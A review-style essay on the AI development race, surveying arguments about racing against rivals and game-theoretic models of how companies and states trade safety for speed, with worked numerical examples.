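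Most leaders do care who wins, particularly when the rival is a state they fear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". When the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard, the White House adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the US must not slow AI down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported.

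In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He complains that nobody has explained which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be, or how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

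### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Some opponents of racing argue that a state would be worse off by its own standards if it raced. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers to the United States: it could lose the race, the race could start a war, and whoever is ahead could lose control of the system, in which case no state would gain the advantage it was racing for.

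Rendall and colleagues explain how a race could lead to war. Racing states automate more of their armed forces, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A state that is losing ground might hand even nuclear launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two states may both believe that they would win. A state that expects that its rival will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles has a reason to strike before that happens. The political scientist James Fearon has replied that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other critics expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. Rendall and colleagues answer that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

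Their argument shows that a race is bad for the two sides taken together, but a leader needs to know whether to slow down when its rival might not. The danger of losing the race is a good reason never to start one, but once a rival is racing, it becomes a reason to race too. Rendall and colleagues make a stronger case with their factual claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the US would give up little by slowing down, and rushing might provoke the race it says it is already in. The danger of losing control is a clearer reason for restraint than the danger of losing the race, because it counts against racing whatever the rival does.

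### Misjudging the lead

A leader can slow down safely only if it knows how far ahead it is. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks Americans systematically underestimate their lead. People in Washington told Qian that the US would be more comfortable with slowing down once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer to the question "How far ahead is far ahead?" In Qian's view, Americans give too little weight to the benchmarks, on which China is consistently months behind, and focus on other Chinese strengths that matter much less.

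Neither China's electricity supply nor the return of Chinese researchers would let China catch up quickly if the US slowed down, according to Qian. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, though many people worry about such researchers going home. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to regulating the speed of development.

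Leaders can also overestimate their lead, because rivals keep some of their best systems to themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public releases that spring would have underestimated it. If a Chinese company did the same, an American leader might slow down because it wrongly believed it was still ahead.

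A leader that underrates its lead will race needlessly, while one that overrates it will let a rival win. It can reduce the damage from either error by slowing down in small steps and speeding up again if a rival gets close. That works only if it learns of the rival's progress in time, which is easier with rivals that publish their models than with a secret government project. But a leader doesn't need to measure its lead exactly to see that it has some room to slow down. If every estimate lies between four months and a year, it can plan on four months.

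### Who ends up in front

Competition may also make the leader more likely to be careless, because careful developers spend time and money on safety that careless ones spend on getting ahead. Suppose that two of four companies are careful and two are careless, and that each careless company is three times as likely to lead as each careful one. Then there is a 75 percent chance that the leader is careless, even though only half the companies are. The leader has the best opportunity to slow down, but on this argument it tends to be among the developers least likely to do so. A survey of what all four companies would do in the lead would therefore overestimate the chance that the actual leader would slow down.

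This argument assumes that caution slows a company down overall. Amodei believes that caution can help a company compete by attracting staff and customers, and that competitors then have to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but Anthropic's position is some evidence against strict selection. By Amodei's account, the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead, yet in November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among public models on Artificial Analysis' index.

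A sceptic could reply that Anthropic leads because its caution has required little sacrifice. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing new products while it announced delays elsewhere, and that outsiders can't check whether a training run really started late. Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner test because the experimenter can see how the winners played. Amodei also concedes a problem with his own strategy, writing that a company can influence others more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

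### "Better us than them"

Every racer can argue that it must win because its rivals would be worse. Anthropic can say this about a less careful company, and the United States and China can say it about each other. If each of three companies is 60 percent sure that it is the most careful, their confidence adds up to 180 percent, although only one can be right. So they are overconfident on average, and each has reason to trust its own judgement less because its rivals are just as sure of themselves.

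The argument can be true for some racers even though so many make it. Some developers are more careful than others, and some governments would use great power worse than others. But a leader who makes the argument sincerely should be able to say how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down. Amodei partly meets this test. He would let democracies slow down by up to the length of their lead, but he also wants that lead to be "as large as possible" and doesn't say when they could stop widening it. Those who only insist that the US must win don't meet the test at all. A leader that claims to be more careful can also let outsiders check the claim, as Amodei has promised to do by admitting independent evaluators.

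In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether expecting a winner-take-all contest helps to create one. In the post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson observed that any new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will refuse to share or cooperate and will put everything it has into winning, which forces its opponents to do the same. Hanson therefore called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy that becomes real once any substantial group believes in it.

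Yudkowsky replied in "Singletons Rule OK", whose title uses Bostrom's word for a world with a single highest decision-maker. He had predicted that an AI able to improve itself could pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought this depended on how the technology would work, and that describing it in a friendlier way wouldn't change the outcome. He also thought a singleton need not be a defeat for everyone else, because its makers could design it to serve all of humanity.

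Hanson's warning applies fully to an assurance game, which mistrust alone can turn into a race, but Yudkowsky is right about a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race even if they used more hopeful language. Yudkowsky's answer also requires rivals to take a leader's word that it means to serve everyone, and a rival that doesn't would have good reason to race, even if the leader were sincere. Talk of "winning" AI is therefore harmful to a leader whose rival hasn't yet decided to race, which is how Rendall and colleagues see China.

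### Wasting the time

A leader could lose part of its lead for no benefit if, for example, it paused only some of its work. When Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. (Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat low.) The group expected a longer delay from Anthropic's rule that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to develop its successors. It estimated that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

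A leader can also pause too early, before there is much to learn, and Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have done so. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. These are objections to particular ways of slowing down, and a leader can meet them by deciding in advance which work will stop and what the safety researchers must achieve before it restarts.

Deciding when to use the lead is harder. A pause just before the danger point lets researchers study the most revealing systems, which favours Bostrom's plan of hurrying first and pausing late. But nobody knows exactly where that point is, and AI that speeds up its own development leaves less time to notice it. WPXI reported that the nonprofit METR has estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland wants the pause as soon as possible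 because an agreement with China would take time to negotiate. A leader that followed Bostrom's plan would learn more from its pause but would begin those negotiations later, if at all.

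## A one-shot model of the race: safety traded for speed

A leader that slows down for safety has to judge how far it can slow before a follower overtakes it. That depends partly on the follower, which can catch up by cutting its own precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small formal model, which later authors have extended or disputed. In the model, each team chooses once how careful to be, and the race ends when one team finishes.

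### The rules

Each team has a fixed capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team with capability 1.5 and safety level 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.5, which scores 0.7.

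After that, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider enmities above 1.

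### How careful the leader can be

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader's is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. The follower's system then works with a probability of about s − 0.2, so overtaking is worth that much to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's system works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower is indifferent between the two when

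s − 0.2 = (1 − e)s, which gives s = 0.2/e.

If the leader is more careful than this, the follower will cut its precautions and win. If the leader is less careful, it runs a risk that it doesn't need to run. The leader's safety level is therefore the capability gap divided by enmity, or 1 if the division gives more than 1, which is the formula in Armstrong and colleagues. With a gap of 0.2, it gives these results:

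| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

Only the follower's enmity enters this calculation. Even a leader that didn't mind losing would run the 80 percent risk against a follower with an enmity of 1. That follower has already given up all its precautions to stay level, so if the leader became more careful, the follower would win and disaster would be certain. The leader could truthfully claim to be the lesser evil, but its goodwill would reduce the risk only if it made the follower mind losing less, for example through a credible promise to share the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

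If safety rises in proportion to the time a team spends on it, the gap can be expressed in months. Suppose that full precautions take six months, as in Bostrom's example of a control mechanism, and that the leader is two months ahead. The gap is then 2/6, or a third. At an enmity of 1, the leader can reach a safety level of a third without falling behind, by spending its whole two-month lead on safety. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend four months on safety, because the follower chooses to spend two months of its own. The leader's time on safety is therefore limited to its lead only when the follower takes no precautions.

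### Skill, numbers and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, and in the only equilibrium nobody takes any precautions. A higher µ always reduces the risk. Nobody can do much to change how important skill is in a given technology, but funders could favour lines of research in which rushing gives little advantage.

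The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
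| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that gives up a little safety gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But its recklessness harms it only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in two with two teams and one time in five with five. If every team knows every team's capability, extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the best two. With µ = 2, that gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

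The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams makes that less likely, so the risk falls from 1.3 to 0.5 percent when µ is 10.

The same reasoning explains why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger. A strong team that knows only its own capability can expect to win, so it takes precautions. If it then learns that a rival is just as strong, it has to cut those precautions. Close races between strong teams are much more common than races in which everyone is weak, so when µ and enmity are high, public knowledge of capabilities is far more dangerous than private knowledge.

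Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that danger rises the more the teams know, but their results are more mixed. Ignorance of all capabilities is always safest. But when enmity and µ are both low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. In the last row of the table, telling both teams everything reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent. It is also hard to imagine a team that doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today's developers can compare themselves on public rankings every few weeks.

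### Adding luck

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the model but lets the lower-scoring of two states win sometimes. How often depends on a number called decisiveness. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 5 and 88 percent if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the result approaches the original model's formula, gap divided by enmity.

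Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state that cuts corners can no longer be sure of gaining anything by it. It also changes the effect of publishing capabilities, which does more good than harm when decisiveness is low. Two states that know they are level then have little to gain from undercutting each other, so both take more precautions, and some states learn that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6.

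Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and higher near the end. If they are right, a leader could usefully show early on how far ahead it is, but the same openness could be dangerous between close rivals in the last months.

They illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while hiding how few he had. The United States believed it was far behind and built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the two countries were close, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. In both cases, states sped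 up because of what they believed about a rival. The cases are weaker evidence about safety, because they compare missile numbers and launch dates rather than the precautions each side took.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn found the opposite of Armstrong's usual result on the number of competitors. Each player in his model decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. The players then compete with what they have built. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chose, so a player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how tight those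 can be.

With more players, each one is less likely to change who wins by loosening its restrictions a little, but a catastrophe would still destroy it. Polborn's formula implies that restraint is hardest to sustain with two players, as long as even the player who most values winning would lose more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. Any player's system can cause a catastrophe in Polborn's model, whereas only the winner's can in Armstrong's, so a team with little chance of winning in Armstrong's model has little to fear from its own recklessness.

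A year later, Polborn and two co-authors built a model in which having more competitors is again harmful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its own on speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

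The model also has a critical number of firms, below which reaching AGI is worth more to a firm than the risk. With more firms than that, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. This can happen if, for example, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −2, and half of all AGI projects end in disaster whoever finishes first. Reaching AGI is then worth −0.5, so every firm would prefer that nobody did. But if rivals are certain to get there, a firm that stays out gets −1 on average, while a firm that joins and wins gets −0.5. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate", since a disaster would reach them anyway.

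This could explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita observes that a firm may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to keep up, so asking for them doesn't necessarily show public spirit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that rivals undervalue waiting because each fears coming second. As evidence, it cites major AI laboratories that closed their safety teams, but a company may close a team for other reasons.

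The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power or other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project would add another competitor, but it could still help if private firms became more careful in response.

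These models give no general rule about how the number of rivals affects safety. The effect depends on whether a careless loser can still cause a disaster, and whether new rivals bring their own resources or divide up what the industry already has. A merger between two leaders is a good idea in the 2026 model but could be a bad one in Polborn's earlier model if it reduced three rivals to two.

### When a promise to go slowly pays

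When firms choose how much to spend on safety, a believed promise of caution can make a difference, though it changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well. The firm gives up some chance of being first but faces a lower risk that anyone, including its rivals, causes a disaster. In some circumstances every firm gains.

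Changing one rule of the Armstrong model shows when this can happen. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and both teams have an enmity of 0.5. If they choose at the same time, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The leader's expected payoff is 0.2, and the follower's is 0.1. If the leader instead chooses first, in public, and binds itself to full safety, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.9. The chance of disaster falls to about 10 percent. The follower's expected payoff rises to 0.9, and the leader's rises to 0.45 even though it loses the race.

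With a gap above 0.2, the leader never gains from such a promise in this version of the model, because it does better by winning with the level of safety its lead already allows. It also doesn't gain if its enmity is close to 1, since it then gets almost nothing from the follower's success. So a leader has most to gain from a promise when it is only slightly ahead and would not greatly mind losing.

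But the promise works only if the leader cannot break it. Once the follower has chosen a safety level just under 0.9, the leader could retake first place by lowering its own level slightly below 1. A follower that expects this will cut its precautions further, the leader will do the same, and both will return to the 80 percent risk.

### Whether states would accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a simpler model for states. Two countries each choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If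 either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the dangers of AGI developed in a hurry.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here works like an assurance game.

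For example, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and get 60 each, though they would get 70 each at the baseline speed. If c is 15, neither wants to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to.

A promise to share the benefits can make mutual restraint an equilibrium. If c is 10 and the winner will give 10 of its 100 to the loser, A becomes 90 and B becomes 50. Accelerating alone then brings only 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than c. A fairly small transfer is enough here because it both lowers A and raises B, so the gap between them narrows by twice the amount transferred. But A also includes military advantage, which a winner can't easily hand over, and the loser has to believe that the winner will keep the promise.

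Restraint is never the best reply to an accelerating rival in this model, because one hurried project already imposes the whole cost c on both countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second hurried project might add to the danger. If it raised the cost by more than 12 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated. The model also assumes that both countries have the same beliefs about the danger. If one thinks c is 5 and the other thinks it is 15, the first will accelerate and the second will follow, though it would have preferred restraint.

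### One finish and one choice

In Armstrong's model, a leader with a large enough lead can be completely safe because the race ends when the leader finishes. If the follower could continue, its carelessness might cause the disaster that the leader had avoided, unless the leader's system could stop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a milder version of this problem, in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk because both states test dangerous systems during the race. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. At an enmity of 1, if neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and both contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would still choose full safety.

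In most of these models, the racers also earn nothing until somebody finishes. Abraham and colleagues instead let countries earn something before AGI arrives. Each country keeps the speed it chose at the start, and AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In the example with c at 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 2 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 20 percent per round, that advantage disappears once a country earns at least 0.5 more per round at the baseline speed than by accelerating alone. A careful developer whose present products sell better may therefore have reason to hold back, even if the final prize alone would make it race.

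The effect of enmity depends less on these assumptions. Less enmity increases safety in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, and a smaller difference between winning and losing does the same in RAND's model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

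The formula of gap divided by enmity, on the other hand, depends on each team choosing its safety level once. The leader has to give up safety in advance because it can't respond if the follower cuts corners. If it could see the follower cutting corners and had time to react, it could stay careful until then, and the follower would have less to gain. The one-shot model also doesn't let a team add precautions if it discovers halfway through that its system is more dangerous than it thought. By contrast, in models with repeated choices, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can change its speed at any time.

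## Models in which rivals watch and respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh completed in September 2026, examines when being able to watch and respond to each other's moves would lead two competing firms to slow down without a government forcing them to. The firms in the model care only about profit, and in a disaster they lose only their own future earnings.

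### A leader that stops to wait

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.6, for example, safety research needs 20 months to catch up with one year of full-speed development.

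The danger depends on the frontier, which is the capability of the leading firm. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only once the frontier passes the threshold. The hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time given that none has yet happened, stays level or rises as the frontier advances. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system above the threshold remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

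A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. The leader runs ahead to the most profitable distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are too far above the threshold. Otherwise, they wait for the threshold if necessary and then advance with it at speed g.

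The leader pauses here out of self-interest, giving up some growth and some of its lead so that it is more likely to survive and collect its later profits. In one example, though, a leader that is already above the threshold does best by racing a little further before it stops.

### When both firms gain from pacing

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard rate above it is a constant λ. Both discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), so the present value of each unit of current yearly profit is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race, profits grow at α − β but the firms may lose everything at rate λ, so the value is 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

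λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. With g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10, profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 6 percent if both pace, so both prefer pacing if the hazard is at least 4 percent a year. For a hazard that grows as the frontier advances, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard. This rate is higher for patient firms, which give more weight to the dangerous later years.

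At a hazard of 8 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 11.1 years of current profit and racing is worth 7.7. But firms that have already passed the threshold must first wait for safety research to catch up. With these numbers, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about three years, but would keep racing if safety research needed longer. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan of hurrying first and pausing late, because a firm that follows it may get so far ahead of safety research that it no longer wants to stop.

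If the hazard is below 4 percent a year, the two firms would rather race forever than pace forever, even if they could sign an enforceable agreement to pace. A hazard of 3 percent a year means a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The public might find that intolerable, but the firms count only their own lost profits. Talks between the firms wouldn't solve this problem unless they came to care about other people's losses; otherwise, somebody else would have to restrain them.

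### Why both can prefer pacing and still race

When both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own development but regains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α and regains nothing. If it is level with its rival, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger either, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier. If it is ahead, slowing down reduces the danger for a while, but its lead shrinks.

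A leader whose rival will race regardless should therefore slow down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, this second cutoff is 10 percent a year. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. In the table, an equilibrium is a pair of plans in which each is the best reply to the other at every point in the game. The plans depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold.

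| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 4% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms level at the threshold never pace permanently |
| Between the cutoffs | 4% to 10% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 10% | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The middle region resembles an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate it with a leader that is at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will pace once it catches up, the leader slows down and both are safe from then on. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of current profit, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. Racing is worth only about 1.5 percent more, but that is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race towards a disaster that both firms would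 rather avoid.

Threats can support pacing in this region. Each firm can plan to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever once either has stopped pacing. The threat is credible because, once one firm is racing, the other's best reply is to race as well. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide class of profit functions, such threats can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer it to racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. However, the most profitable arrangement isn't always the safest, because for some parameter values firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

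Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because developers don't have to slow down as much to match it. Raising g from 0.6 to 0.8 would halve both cutoffs in the example, to 2 and 5 percent. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the frontier's distance from the threshold.

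### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond to a rival's acceleration only after noticing it, and AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

During the lag, a firm that has promised to pace can race in secret. If g is 0.6, six months of secret racing gives it a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing, because both then move at the same speed. Longer lags increase the gain from cheating. In the low region, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag, while above the upper cutoff it can be an equilibrium at any lag. In between, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium only up to a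 maximum lag.

In the formula from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that maximum depends heavily on the hazard and on how much profits depend on being ahead. In the running example, it is about four and a half months at a constant hazard of 4.2 percent a year, but almost two years at 5 percent. If profits depended much more on being ahead, with α = 1 and β = 0.9, it would be less than four months at 5 percent. Ordinary delays between training and release therefore matter most when the danger only just justifies pacing, or when a small lead is worth a lot.

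Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedded evaluators, independent assessors with nearly an employee's access to a company, who could shorten or remove the lag.

This seems to contradict the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, whose full-information case Bova and colleagues also use. In that model, knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger. The results differ because teams in the one-shot model choose their precautions only once, while a firm in the later model can still change its speed after learning what its rival is doing, so it can be careful for as long as its rival is. If so, an evaluator could provide much of the benefit at less risk by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing exactly how capable its systems were. The one-shot result becomes the better guide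 near the end of a close race, when there may be no time left to respond.

Faster news can do harm even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop but never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that their rival is rational, they stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

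Faster news can do harm when each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms could stop together on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other followed. With faster news, a firm loses less by going first, but it also has more reason to ignore the agreed date and wait for proof that its rival has stopped. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational rather than the type that never stops. If the rates in the example are yearly, stopping together is possible when news takes more than 2.3 years on average, and going first is worthwhile when it takes less than about seven months. Between those limits, every equilibrium ends in disaster. This is an objection to slightly better monitoring, but a narrow one, because with these parameters faster news does this damage only if each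 firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model that first appeared in December 2025, leads to the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In this model, two rivals can each deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would harm both equally. The size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy.

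Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D each side's loss in a catastrophe, and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

- for the side that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the side that doesn't: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them, and deploying is better than being second whenever πV is greater than I. For example, if π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, each side wants to deploy first once V is above 20. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 120. The range between 20 and 120 is the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect a loss. At V = 60, the side that deploys expects −30 and the other side expects −50. If D rises to 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

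The result depends on what happens to a player that waits. The −50 is based on the assumption that its rival deploys instead, with the same risk. The paper explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default, not as something the player could influence. If both sides held back, each would get 0, which is better than −30, and a larger D would make holding back more attractive. The paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. In that case, the paper assumes that a state that waits survives, and the expected gain needed to justify a first strike rises with the harm a nuclear war would cause.

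In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the rival may slow down in response. A leader can also reduce the danger for a time by slowing down alone, so above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold slows down even if its rival never will. In the suicide region, both sides are ready to deploy and waiting achieves nothing. That model is therefore a much better description of the last days of a close race between rivals that can't reach an agreement than of the years before.

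The two models also make different predictions about a limited disaster that reveals how dangerous the technology is. If the disaster convinced Fudenberg and Koh's firms that the hazard was 6 percent a year rather than 3, pacing would become possible. In the suicide region, such a warning would change nothing unless it led governments or the players themselves to change the payoffs. The warning could even speed up the race if each side trusted its own system more than its rival's, which is the "better us than them" argument. Suppose each side believes that its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With D at 100, deploying first then reduces the expected loss by 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, and a larger D strengthens the incentive.

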